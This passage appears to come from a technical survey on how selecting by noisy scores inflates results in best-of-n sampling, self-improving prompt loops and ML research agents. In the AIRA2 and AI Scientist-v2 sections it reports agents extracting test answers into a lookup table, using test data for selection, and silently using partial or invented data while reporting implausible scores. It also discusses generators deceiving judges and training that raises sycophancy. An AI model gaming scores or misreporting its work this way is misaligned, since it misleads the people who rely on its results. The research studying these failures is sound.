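Another approach is to favor high scores without always taking the top one. *Exponential tilting* chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score and β sets how strongly the score counts. With β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and with a very large β it is effectively the same as taking the top score. If three proposals score 8, 7 and 5, they are chosen 71%, 26% and 4% of the time with β = 1, and 55%, 33% and 12% with β = 0.5. Verdun and colleagues used this weighting in a 2025 method called *soft best-of-n*, and Aminian and colleagues studied it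 the same year with imperfect reward models.

Softening limits how much any single score matters but gives up some of the gain. If the errors are normal and unbiased, choosing anything other than the top score does worse on average. When Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with tilting, the best gain grew with the judge's training data, as it did with best-of-n. The judge's knowledge seems to limit the gain whichever selection method a team uses.

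Tilting is also a poor defence against heavy-tailed errors. With β = 1, a proposal that the judge overrates by 14 points gets more than a million times the weight of an equally good proposal with no error. Kwa and colleagues proved a related result for training, where developers often penalise divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. If the score is heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence by rarely producing extremely overrated outputs. Picking at random from the top tenth of the pool avoids this weakness, because every candidate in that group has the same chance of being picked, however large its error.

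### What selection spares and what it costs

Selection leaves the model unchanged, so a team that discovers its judge favours polished proposals can rescore the same 16 with a better judge. If the team had trained the model on the judge's scores, it would have to retrain the model.

In Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths questions in a format that prevented it from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. It judged its own answers, and training then made the accepted ones more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, and 91% of its wrong answers, up from 65%, but its accuracy had not improved.

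Judges that played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers after it. A Gemma model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 76% to 92%, and a Llama model's from 48% to 57%. In 255 cases, three judges from different families all accepted the model's answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the judge's scores did not become inflated. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, only three of five runs showed the same inflation.

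Selection does not protect against habits the generator already has. Developers have trained most chatbots on human preferences or on reward models that imitate those preferences, so their proposals may be persuasive before any selection. A generator that was trying to deceive the judge would be a case of adversarial Goodhart, and selecting its most convincing outputs would help it succeed.

The main drawback of selection is the amount of computing it takes. Best-of-16 needs 16 proposals and at least 16 reviews for every proposal the team uses. Training takes a lot of computing up front, but the improved model then needs only one attempt per proposal.

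### Training on the winners

Many developers select the outputs a judge scores highest and then train the model to imitate them. This removes most of the protection that selection alone offers. Suppose the model learns to imitate the winners of best-of-16 perfectly, and the judge gives the same proposal the same score every time. A single output from the new model is then like the best of 16 from the original. A second round of best-of-16 is like taking the best of 256 from the original model, and a third is like taking the best of 4,096. The limit on how much more probable an output can become grows from 16 times to 4,096 times, although the team never looks at more than 16 candidates at a time.

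Africa and Mani tested several methods that train a model on its own outputs. Training reduced cheating on tests in 63% of runs, but reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, in only 25% of runs and usually increased it. When the model trained on its own answers without selection, sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 percentage points). When it trained on whichever of three answers it was most confident in, sycophancy rose by 4.2 points. Selecting the training answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy.

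Selection explains only part of these results. Cheating on tests fell about as much when the model trained on single unselected answers as when it trained on the best of several, and Africa and Mani think the change in the style and content of the training examples matters more than which answer is selected. Sycophancy rose mainly in models that had not had the usual training to follow instructions. In a Llama model that had, the average change was close to zero.

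A generator can also adapt without training if its prompt includes earlier proposals and their scores. It can then write more proposals like the high-scoring ones, including those that scored well because of the judge's bias. The next 16 proposals no longer come from the generator's original distribution, so the limit of n no longer applies to them. A kind of proposal that the generator would write once in 10,000 attempts may become common after it sees one that scored 9. Unlike a change made by training, this one lasts only while the scores stay in the prompt.

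## Loops that keep every change that scores better

Many automated systems improve an instruction, a program or an agent by changing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise its score. The current version is the *incumbent*. In each round, or generation, a language model proposes K changed versions, and a program scores them on the same selection set as the incumbent. If the best one has a positive measured gain, meaning it scores higher than the incumbent, it replaces the incumbent. This replacement is called a *commit*, and committing any positive gain is called *greedy acceptance*.

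A loop of 20 generations gives luck 20 chances to decide the outcome, usually on the same items.

### Noise from the items on which two versions differ

Suppose the selection set has 16 questions. A rewritten instruction gets two questions right that the current one got wrong, and one wrong that the current one got right. The measured gain is 1/16, or about 6 percentage points. Both versions did equally well on the other 13 questions, so those questions provide no information about which version is better.

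In Hu and Tang's model of this step, the per-question variance of the measured gain is the share of questions on which the two versions differ, minus the square of the true gain. If two roughly equal versions differ on 10% of questions, the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n), or 7.9 points with 16 questions and 2.0 points with 256. With 16 questions, an equally good rewrite would then outscore the current version about one time in three.

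An unchanged model can give different results from one run to the next. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice on 200 maths problems with random sampling switched off. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The main cause was that the server processes requests in batches. In a direct test, sending requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4.

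All the rewrites share some of the noise. If the incumbent was lucky on these 16 questions, every rewrite will look worse than it is. This shared noise can decide whether the highest-scoring rewrite beats the incumbent. In Hu and Tang's runs, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance was specific to each rewrite, and the rest was shared.

Requiring a positive gain also adds to the overstatement, as any threshold does. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 7.9 points worse than the incumbent and the noise has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The loop will commit the rewrite about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages about 12 points, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about 4 points on average.

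### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested greedy loops in which small Qwen language models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from one short sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. Hu and Tang measured true progress on 600 held-out items.

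In some runs, every proposal was scored on the held-out items. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites helped, which is unsurprising because the starting instruction was three words long. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of proposals were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The average later proposal lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models did not write much better proposals.

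They then ran a preregistered study, writing down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They ran each loop eight times for each combination of model, task and acceptance rule. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
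| More selection items reduce the overstatement | Held in three of four settings; the reduction on Banking77 was 10.5 points but not quite significant (p = 0.058) |
| More selection items increase the true gain | Held on TREC for both models, but not on GSM8K |
| Greedy loops with 16 items make the model worse on Banking77 | Failed: accuracy changed by −0.6 ± 0.7 points |
| A threshold calibrated on earlier runs beats greedy acceptance | Failed: it was 2.1 ± 1.1 points worse |
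| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats greedy acceptance | Failed: it was 1.6 ± 1.2 points worse |

The ± figures are standard errors. Some loops made real progress despite the overstatement. On TREC, the smaller model gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy with 16 selection items and 24.2 with 256, although the larger set required 16 times as many scored answers.

### Competent starting points and two prompt optimizers

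A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs. After that, only 5% of its rewrites helped on TREC. On Banking77, 45% helped, but only 5% helped by more than two points.

They also tested two published tools that optimize instructions. GEPA uses a language model to study failures and rewrite the instruction, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions and searches among them. The table compares the gains, in points, on the selection set with the true gains on held-out items.

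| Method and task | Selection-set gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Selection-set gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
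| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The loop figures come from only four runs per condition, and the difference in true gain between 16 and 256 items was not significant. Hu and Tang added four more runs per condition after seeing these results, and those runs showed a similar overstatement. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so the inflation affects the score GEPA uses for selection, not its published gains.

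GEPA's true gain did not grow with the validation set, because a smaller set lets it try more versions for the same number of scored answers. After scoring 2,250 answers, GEPA had collected 91 versions with 16 validation items and nine with 256. On TREC, its true gain was almost the same with 16 items (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0), but the gain measured on the validation set was 45.0 points with 16 items and 17.0 with 256. MIPROv2 chose from practically the same pool of instructions with either set, so using fewer items could only make its choice worse, and on TREC the smaller set halved its true gain.

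The normal model predicted how GEPA's overstatement would vary with the number of validation items, but where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also uses the validation set to build its pool, which the model does not account for.

### Drift and lock-in

A greedy loop can get steadily worse while recording only gains. Hu and Tang prove this for a loop that draws new selection items in each generation and whose proposals are all equally harmful. Suppose each of four proposals is 5 points worse than the incumbent and differs from it on 10% of items, and half the noise variance is shared among the proposals. With 16 items, the top-scoring proposal scores higher than the incumbent in about 54% of generations, and the loop commits it, so true accuracy falls by 2.7 points per generation on average. With 256 items, the loop commits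 a proposal in only about 2% of generations, and the average loss is 0.1 points.

The evidence for this downward drift in real loops is mixed. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs, the smaller model lost an average of 5.4 points on Banking77 with 16 items, but there were only three runs, and the preregistered runs did not reproduce the loss. In another exploratory test, on TREC, loops that drew 64 new items in each generation made 33 commits over three runs, while loops that kept the same 64 items made 16. The loops that drew new items also ended with a smaller true gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3.

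Reusing the same items can protect a loop from drift, because the incumbent's lucky score stays on record. Suppose a team revises a proposal ten times without making it better or worse, and the reviewer scores each version once, with her usual noise of 1.73 points. If the team keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. A new revision that is truly one point better will beat it only 19% of the time, and one that is a point worse will beat it 3% of the time. If the reviewer scored both versions afresh, the chances would be 66% and 34%. Keeping the old score therefore blocks most real improvements, but also nearly all harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this effect *lock-in*.

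Some of their results fit this account. In the preregistered greedy loops with 16 items, the incumbent's inflation grew by 13.6 points by the second half of the run. Commits against an incumbent that the loop had already selected on the same items overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 points the model implies for new items. This is expected if a lucky incumbent raised the bar for later proposals.

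It is much less clear how many real improvements lock-in blocks. Hu and Tang scored every proposal on held-out items in some runs. In the later generations of those runs, only 1.7% of proposals beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But most of those held-out gains were under 1.8 points, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement, and only 2.3% of proposals beat the incumbent by more than that. Hu and Tang describe lock-in as a possible mechanism and did not isolate it as a cause.

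### Stricter acceptance rules

If most proposals are harmful, a positive gain is weak evidence, and a stricter rule seems sensible. When the noise is independent and normal, the best threshold for one decision is

threshold = (average harm of a proposal) × (noise variance) / (variance of true effects).

In earlier TREC runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, later proposals were on average 7.2 points worse than the incumbent, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. If the noise has a standard deviation of 7.9 points, as in the example with 16 items, the loop should commit a proposal only if it scores at least 8.7 points above the incumbent. With 256 items, the threshold falls to about half a point.

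Another approach is a statistical test on the items where the proposal and the incumbent differ. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) presents a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of the total on the proposal at each differing item. The total grows by half when the proposal is right and the incumbent wrong, and shrinks by half in the opposite case. The loop accepts the proposal once the total reaches 20 units, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses. If the proposal is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. This holds even if the loop checks the total after every item and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

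ZayxShawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 reused selection items and 120 audit items. In one test, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that a proposal could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three commits per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the audit items. PACE committed only the one real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with the same large gain, so the extra commits did no lasting damage there.

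In a second test there was no large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 commits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance, while PACE committed almost nothing and stayed at the starting accuracy. Hu and Tang saw similar losses in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered runs. ZayxShawn also found the loss clearest in the weakest model, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost nothing even though all its commits were unjustified.

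Hu and Tang evaluated acceptance rules on single decisions as well as on whole runs. With 16 new items per decision, greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision on average. The calibrated threshold raised it by 0.28 points. PACE raised it by only 0.02 points, because 16 items rarely provide enough wins for it to accept a change.

In complete runs on reused items, the calibrated threshold lost its advantage, and none of the other rules in the preregistered study reliably beat greedy acceptance. The study did not include PACE in its published form, which remains untested in those loops.

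Strict rules block the early commits that bring large real gains. With 16 items, a standard significance test requires at least five more wins than losses, a measured gain of 31 points. On TREC with the smaller model, that test allowed two commits in eight runs, compared with 22 for greedy acceptance, and ended 7.4 points lower. Lock-in may also already block some of the commits that a stricter threshold would, which would reduce the benefit of a new rule. Many commits that pass a stricter rule are still harmful. In the single-decision test with 16 items, the calibrated threshold cut the share of decisions that led to a commit from 44% to 8%, but 59% of its commits were harmful, about the same as under greedy acceptance.

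The preregistered comparison could have missed a small benefit. Hu and Tang calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the calibrated threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so a large benefit is very unlikely in these settings.

PACE's guarantee also applies to each proposal separately, so a loop that tests 100 proposals no better than the incumbent may commit five of them on average. The guarantee doesn't hold if the loop tests the best of four proposals or reuses the items.

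### Checking the gain on 64 new items

Measuring a loop's progress is easier than improving it. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the latest incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This check takes 128 scored answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses over 20 generations.

In 151 such loops, the gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical error (the root mean square) was 15.5 points. Retesting on the 64 new items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. That is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so the check cannot show whether a particular loop made modest progress. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

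The check is most useful when the selection set is small. For loops with 256 selection items, the gain measured on the selection set had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item check. The estimate from the larger selection set was slightly biased but more precise.

Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra items. Based on the logic of the breeder's equation, they shrank each commit's measured lead to the share they estimated was real from the loop's own data. This removed nearly all the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks, because it doesn't capture the luck that an incumbent accumulates on reused items.

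### Audits of other self-improving agents

An agent's scaffold, also called its *harness*, includes its prompts, tools and memory. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that repeatedly rewrites the harness using results from a set of tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of 89 command-line tasks, and larger models than Hu and Tang's, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The method evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, and the researchers used 10 more to choose the best one, which they tested on the remaining 34. Average success on those 34 tasks was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness.

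Much of the apparent gain from evolving a harness on the tasks used to score it came from having several attempts. When automatic tests identified correct solutions, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks in at least one of five attempts. Five independent attempts with the original harness solved 82.0%, and five attempts that each built on the last solved 87.1%.

The same researchers found large benefits in unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The model received detailed feedback throughout and only had to do well on one task, so its changes did not need to carry over to new tasks. Terminal-Bench may also leave little room for improvement, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Evo-Bench* (2026) also reports a more favourable result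 for harness evolution, with two models' overall and validation scores both rising when they had 48 hours instead of 24.

Some agents that keep notes on past tasks have no acceptance step. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such methods on web-browsing tasks. The better one raised the success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but this gain was not statistically significant over three runs. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the success rate was 4.5 points lower than without notes. Adding notes also increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, because chance events early in a run affect the notes the agent uses later. Repeating a run can therefore change the apparent benefit of self-improvement.

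Frequent small gains are also hard to interpret. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, compared 15 language models in evolutionary searches and found that the models that most often improved on the best score so far finished with the best final scores. On tasks such as finding a short route between cities, the score is exact, so each improvement is real. The instruction-writing tasks were scored on a finite validation set, where a search that keeps candidates with lucky scores would show the same pattern.

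### From instructions to research

Hu and Tang's loops edited instructions for small models, and every question had a known answer. The largest model that proposed edits had 27 billion parameters. Hu and Tang did not test research papers, code or agents. ZayxShawn's experiments were also limited to prompts and used one family of small models. A loop that revises a research proposal has no set of questions to score, so independent reviewers would have to replace the selection items. PACE's rule would then require at least eight reviewers to prefer the revision before the team accepted it.

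Reviewers' biases could also disable parts of such a loop. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents that build up a collection of skills and drop those that don't help. Dropping skills still worked when the judge made random errors. But once the judge passed failures at a rate above a sharp threshold, it stopped working however much data the agent collected, and the problem often didn't show in the agent's average performance.

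## Research agents that search on validation scores

Research agents run the same kind of loop on whole machine-learning experiments. Each candidate is a program that trains a model, and scoring one can take hours. The search is usually guided by a *validation score*, which measures how well the model predicts labelled data it did not train on. MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions, also has test sets that agents should never see, so researchers can compare the score that guided a search with the result on new data. A program earns a medal if its test score would have placed it high enough among the human competitors, and an agent's *medal rate* is the share of its attempts that earn one.

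### How an agent grows a tree of programs

Toledo and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which program to change next. Under each rule, a language model made the change by repairing a crashed program, improving a working one or combining two.

A *greedy* agent always improves the program with the highest validation score. *Monte Carlo tree search* also gives less explored branches a chance. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

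Q + c · √(ln N_parent / N),

where Q is the branch's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much exploration counts. Suppose c is 0.25 and the parent has had 20 visits. A branch that averages 0.80 over 15 visits gets 0.91, and one that averages 0.75 over 5 visits gets 0.94, so the search explores the lower-scoring branch. Because Q is an average, one lucky program also has less influence than it would in a greedy search. The *evolutionary* agent picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores and replaces the weakest programs with the offspring.

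All three agents relied on scores that each program computed for itself, usually by *five-fold cross-validation*. The program splits the training data into five parts, trains on four and scores the model on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring once, and averages the five scores. A language model then read the score from the program's output. Because each program did its own scoring, two competing programs could use different data splits and scoring code.

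### Choosing the final program

Toledo and colleagues ran the agents for 24 hours on 22 of the competitions. With AIDE, an earlier greedy agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

They then let the agents search on validation scores but chose the final program from each search by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Using test scores throughout the search as well brought the total gain to 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolution, 15 for their own greedy agent and 16.6 for AIDE. Changing only the final choice produced the whole gain for tree search and evolution, but only part of it, though more than 60%, for the greedy agents. This is probably because a greedy agent puts all its later work into whichever program has the top score.

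These gains are an upper limit on what a better final choice could achieve. Suppose a search produces 50 programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 500 items. The luckiest program could score about 84% on the test set, and choosing by test score would count the extra 4 points as a gain. Because the programs are equally good, even a perfect judge of true quality would do no better than a random pick.

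Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best test result among them raised the medal rate by about 10 points. The best of the three results is also partly due to luck, but this method needs no test scores until the end. A laboratory could similarly run full trials of three finalists instead of one.

### Fixed data and hidden labels

In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers then built an agent with a more reliable score. They randomly divided each competition's labelled data into three parts before the search began, and used the same division for every candidate and run.

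| Share of the data | Use | Who sees the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Training models | The agents |
| 10% | Scores that guide the search | Only the scoring program |
| 10% | Choosing the final program | Only the scoring program |

When an agent submits a program, separate software runs it in a different container (an isolated computing environment) and returns only the score. The agent cannot change the scoring code or read the answers. Scores on the last 10% stay hidden from the search until it ends. The reported result comes from the competition's own test set, which remains separate.

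AIRA2 is an evolutionary agent with eight workers, each with its own GPU. It chooses parents by rank instead of raw score, with a probability proportional to (N − rank + 1)⁵ in a population of N. With 100 programs, the top one is chosen about 6% of the time, and the top ten together about 47%. A first-place program with an absurdly high score is therefore chosen no more often than if it led by a small margin.

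Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 MLE-bench competitions. They measured its *percentile rank* on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last. They also ran versions of the system that each lacked one part. The table shows the average percentile rank with the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
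| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without the evaluation protocol | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Independent attempts (best-of-K) | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Without the protocol, agents scored their own programs on splits they chose themselves, and two more days of search brought no improvement. With it, the rank rose by 4.2 points over the same period. In the table, the protocol improved the rank by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, while the paper's text gives slightly smaller gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points. The standard errors are about 3.5 to 4.3 points, so the protocol clearly helped, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

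Choosing the final program by its test score would have added only about 4 more points of percentile rank. This gap is not directly comparable to Toledo and colleagues' 9 to 13 points, which are in medal rate.

### Search compared with independent attempts

In the best-of-K version, the eight workers wrote each program from scratch, without seeing earlier attempts. K was the number of programs they finished in the time allowed, and the program with the best score on the last 10% of the data won. Tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours raised this version's rank by only 1.2 points, partly because the expected maximum grows slowly with K. If K rose from 100 to 300, for example, κ would rise only from 2.51 to 2.88.

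After 72 hours, the full system was 10.8 points ahead of best-of-K, and evolution on one GPU had nearly caught up with independent attempts on eight. Search gains more because it can build on partial successes. In a competition on predicting molecular properties, one agent gave a model an additional quantity to predict, and the model's score fell. The next agent read the logs and saw that training had stopped after 15 minutes of a possible nine hours, while the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and earned a bronze medal, and later changes earned gold. A greedy search would have abandoned the idea after the lower score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this example because it went well, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens.

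Search also depends more on the score, because it uses the score to choose every parent. At 72 hours, best-of-K with reliable scores was about 9 points ahead of evolution with self-reported scores. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so this comparison is less certain than the others.

### Noise or memorised data

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that unreliable scoring caused the decline in test results during long searches. Earlier work had attributed it to overfitting, in which programs fit the particular validation data and not the underlying problem. If AIRA2's programs had been overfitting the 10% of data that guided the search, choosing the final program by its score on that data should have given worse test results as the search went on, but the results kept improving. Choosing on a separate 10% that the search had never used made only a marginal difference.

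This is good evidence against overfitting in these runs. It also suggests that the separate data for the final choice contributed little, and that most of the benefit came from the protocol's fixed data, hidden labels and external scoring. The experiment removed all of these at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

The word "noise" covers two kinds of error here. A program that happens to choose an easy split gets a lucky score, which a new split would correct. A program can also have a bias in its own scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe one that predicts which of two chatbots' answers a person would prefer. It stored the true outcomes as words but told the scoring function to expect numbers, and the function then reported a perfect score for any predictions. Rerunning the program would give the same perfect score every time, and no correctly scored program could beat it.

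Lucky splits alone should slow progress but not reverse it. A lasting decline requires errors that are occasionally enormous, like the perfect score, or that favour worse programs. Without the protocol, AIRA2's results fell from 56.8 to 56.3, a change far smaller than the standard error, so they show a standstill rather than a clear decline. Either kind of error could have caused the standstill, as could the lock-in that affects loops with small selection sets.

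Scoring every program on the same items reduces the effect of luck because the programs then share much of their error. Suppose 1,000 items guide the search, and any two equally good programs differ in correctness on 10% of them. The error specific to each program then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good programs would look about 1.9 points too good, and the best of 2,000 about 2.4 points.

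By this calculation, ten times more compute adds little inflation. But the calculation assumes that agents learn nothing from the scores, whereas AIRA2's agents see each score and revise their programs in response. Over thousands of rounds, they could adapt to the particular items that guide the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute. They also note that many winning Kaggle solutions are public, so a longer search may give the language model more chances to recall one.

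Hiding the labels does not help when an agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found that only six of those results were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, an agent had downloaded a public copy of the dataset, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a best published result of 0.78. A selector using only the score would have chosen that program.

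### Google's tree search for scientific software

Aygün and colleagues' system also searches on a measured score, and how much its results show depends on which data guided the search. The table compares five of its tasks.

| Task | Data that guided the search | Data for the reported result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining genetic data from single cells | A separate dataset | Six benchmark datasets with 1.7 million cells | 40 of 87 methods beat every published method |
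| Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions | The preceding six weeks | The weeks that followed, in the 2024–25 season | Average error of 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast |
| Predicting activity in a zebrafish brain | 10% of the recording | Another 20% | Beat the other methods, except when predicting one step ahead |
| Computing difficult integrals | 19 integrals | 19 other integrals | Solved 17 to within 3% |
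| One program for all kinds of forecasting | The whole GIFT-Eval benchmark | The same benchmark | Highly competitive on the leaderboard |

The single-cell result is strong because nearly half of the 87 new methods beat the published ones on new data. The best new method improved on the best published one by 14%, but that figure is probably somewhat inflated because it is the maximum of many results on the benchmark. The held-out integrals have exact answers, so they test only whether the program works beyond the examples that guided the search. The standard routine failed on all 19, but Aygün and colleagues had picked the integrals for that reason.

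The forecasting results need more caution. In a separate COVID-19 comparison, 14 strategies beat the official combined forecast, but over only three forecast dates. Forecasts for 52 states and territories in the same few weeks share many errors, so they provide far fewer than 52 independent tests. The search for the general forecasting program optimized the average score on the entire GIFT-Eval benchmark, so no dataset was held out.

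A referee in the paper's *Peer Review File* called the best of 1,000 single attempts a weak baseline for the Kaggle competitions, and two referees objected that the submitted version did not report the computing used. Without those figures, the comparison can't show that search is better with equal computing. AIRA2's comparison with best-of-K is more informative because both versions had the same eight GPUs for the same time. The first referee also pointed out that users must design the score, although the method depends on it.

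### Test results in the choice of what to report

A test set protects the final result from selection bias only if nobody uses it to choose among candidates. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined this in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers about it. In both systems, the language model that judges completed experiments can see the test results.

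Luo and colleagues had the systems work on an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no language model could know the answers from its training. From each of 20 projects they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system's judge had to pick the best experiment from a set of five, 200 times with the original results and 200 times with the reversed ones. A judge that ignored test results would have chosen the same way in both cases.

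| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test results were reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, AI Scientist-v2 chose that experiment almost half the time. It was using the test set for selection, so the chosen experiment's test score was no longer an unbiased estimate of its quality.

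The experiment shows that the leak exists, but not how much it inflates published results. Test and validation results rarely conflict this sharply in practice. The test set in this task had 10,000 items, so the best of five programs that are right 80% of the time would score at most about half a percentage point above its true accuracy. With 50 such programs and 500 test items, the inflation could reach 4 points, as in the earlier example.

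Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data. However, they found that both sometimes used only part of the data or invented a new dataset, and that the finished paper did not always mention it. In one test, they flipped some of the labels at random, so that no honest method could be expected to score above 70% or 80%. AI Scientist-v2 reported more than 97% in four of its 20 runs.

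### Choosing experiments and manuscripts by judgment

AI Scientist-v2, described by Yamada and colleagues, first sets aside experiments that crash or produce unclear charts. A language model then chooses among the rest based on their performance, how training progressed and the quality of the charts. The system repeats this process in each of four stages, from building a first working version to testing which components matter.

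At the end of each stage, the system reruns the chosen experiment several times with different random starting points and reports the average and the spread. This partly corrects the winner's curse, because the reruns were not used in the selection. But they use the same data, so they do not remove any luck that came from the test set.

People made the final choices when Yamada and colleagues tested the system. They had it generate about 40 ideas for an ICLR workshop and picked three. The system ran the full process several times for each idea, and they submitted the best manuscript for each without editing it. The workshop's reviewers did not know which of the 43 submissions came from the system. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and scored the other two below it. As agreed in advance, Yamada and colleagues withdrew the successful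 paper after the review.

The reviewers took no part in choosing the manuscripts, so their scores are a fair check on the three as a group. But 6.33 is the highest of the three averages, so it is probably somewhat too high for that paper. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of manuscripts chosen this way runs from about 1% to 91%. Unselected manuscripts would presumably do worse. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does.

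Selection by people and peer review did not prevent a basic flaw in the successful paper. Yamada and colleagues examined its code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. Luo and colleagues' results suggest why reviewers miss such problems. They asked a language model to identify projects with data leakage, which they had mostly planted themselves. The model was right 45.5% of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than guessing, and 80% when it also saw the code and logs.

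### Co-Scientist's tournament

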